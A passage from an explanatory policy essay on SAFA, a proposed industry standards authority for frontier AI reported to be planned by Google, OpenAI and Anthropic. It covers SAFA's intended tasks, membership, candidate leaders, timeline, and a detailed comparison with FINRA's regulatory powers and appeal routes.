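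The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Self-regulation may therefore be a first stage, with officials joining later. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet hadn't verified them.

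According to 李's account, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support tests by outsiders before a company releases a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- set out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily
- decide what qualifications outside auditors need

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the government, but some people in the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

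The group also hadn't settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models probably won't be part of the first round of assessments, but 李 reported that SAFA's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing, so three companies could end up defining "frontier model" for competitors who had no say in the definition.

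The choice of leaders could reduce or worsen this problem. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. The names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the group. Barnes knows a great deal about testing models, but METR is one of the assessors working inside OpenAI, and SAFA would set the qualifications for outside auditors. She would have to stay out of decisions that affected METR.

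In early December 2026, SAFA was most likely still a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but days earlier The Information had reported that the three companies hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies do not appear to have announced an October launch.

On 3 December the White House met the signatories of its AI accord to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* doesn't mention SAFA in its summary of the meeting. The omission is weak evidence, because half of the signatories aren't among SAFA's founders. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If SAFA opens in 2027, its founders will already have hired their auditors by the time it can say who is qualified.

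### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA is private, but its power comes from federal law. Brokerage firms generally have to join it to deal with the public, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to stop doing so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most changes to its rules.

| | The Forum | SAFA, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
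| Who interprets the rules? | Each developer interprets its own framework; the Forum offers definitions that bind nobody | SAFA would set out how to carry out voluntary promises; no report says who would settle disputes | FINRA, subject to the SEC and the courts |
| Who can appeal, and to whom? | No appeal; anyone can send a comment | No arrangement reported | A firm or broker that loses a case can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court |
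| Who can punish? | Nobody, unless the bylaws allow expulsion | Not yet set out | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel; the SEC can also act |
| Who supervises? | A board of members' representatives | No government body | The SEC |

If FINRA wants to announce an interpretation of one of its own rules that goes beyond what the rule fairly implies, it generally has to file the interpretation with the SEC as a rule change, and the SEC invites public comment. OpenAI did not have to follow a similar procedure when it explained its own framework in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

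This system has also given meaning to words as vague as "significant". Brokers who earn a commission on each trade may be tempted to trade too often, so FINRA's rules prohibit them from recommending "excessive" trading. The rules don't set a numerical threshold, and no single test is decisive. But two rough figures have emerged from the many cases that FINRA and the SEC have decided. Trading is generally excessive if the broker replaces the whole value of the account more than six times in a year, or if the account would have to earn more than 20% a year just to cover its costs.

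Suppose an account holds $50,000 on average, and over a year the broker buys $400,000 worth of shares for it and charges $12,000. The purchases total eight times the account's average value, and the charges are 24% of it. The customer can do this calculation herself and see that she has a strong case, although the broker can still argue that the trading suited her.

These figures came from disputes over particular brokerage accounts, where someone had to reach a decision and give reasons, and nobody had to agree on them in advance. The meaning of "significant uplift" could become clearer in the same way, perhaps beginning with a ruling on whether a rise from 10% to 20% counts. It would take longer, because there are thousands of brokerage firms and only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. Some of the evidence would also have to stay secret. Still, the next company would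 learn more from even a few published decisions than from the Forum's brief.

An AI regulator that copied FINRA exactly would let the researcher complain without guaranteeing her a decision. Customers' complaints to FINRA may prompt an investigation, but customers generally can't appeal if FINRA decides not to bring a case. They can usually take a claim for lost money to arbitration, and the broker has to take part, but the researcher hasn't lost any money.

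Government supervision affects FINRA's powers as well as its fairness. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court was concerned that a private organisation was using power that came from federal law without enough federal control. A purely voluntary SAFA would be less likely to face that objection, but only because it would lack such power, so a company it expelled could keep selling its models.

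If SAFA carries out its plans, it would close two of the gaps in the Forum's work. It would set out how companies should carry out their promises, whereas the Forum mostly reports how they already do. It would also decide who is qualified to check the companies, which the Forum's report on third-party assessments left open. The researcher might then have a standard for measuring uplift and a qualified auditor who could tell the company that it had measured uplift wrongly.

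She would still have no one to appeal to if the auditor agreed with the company, and no report explains what SAFA could do if the auditor disagreed and the company ignored the auditor. Like the Forum, SAFA would have no outside supervision, though it would have three founders where the Forum has six members. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that such bodies may not solve the underlying problems, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern.

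The founders could deal with some of this by signing a contract to publish every auditor's findings, let outsiders submit objections, and pay a penalty if an independent panel ruled against them. Nothing in the reports suggests that they have decided to do this, and antitrust law would affect which conduct they could penalize.

State law might give SAFA more power than its founders do. If Illinois officials accepted only auditors who met SAFA's qualifications for the state's annual audits, even developers that had refused to join SAFA could not ignore it. SAFA would then have some of FINRA's power over its competitors, without an agency like the SEC to review how it used that power.
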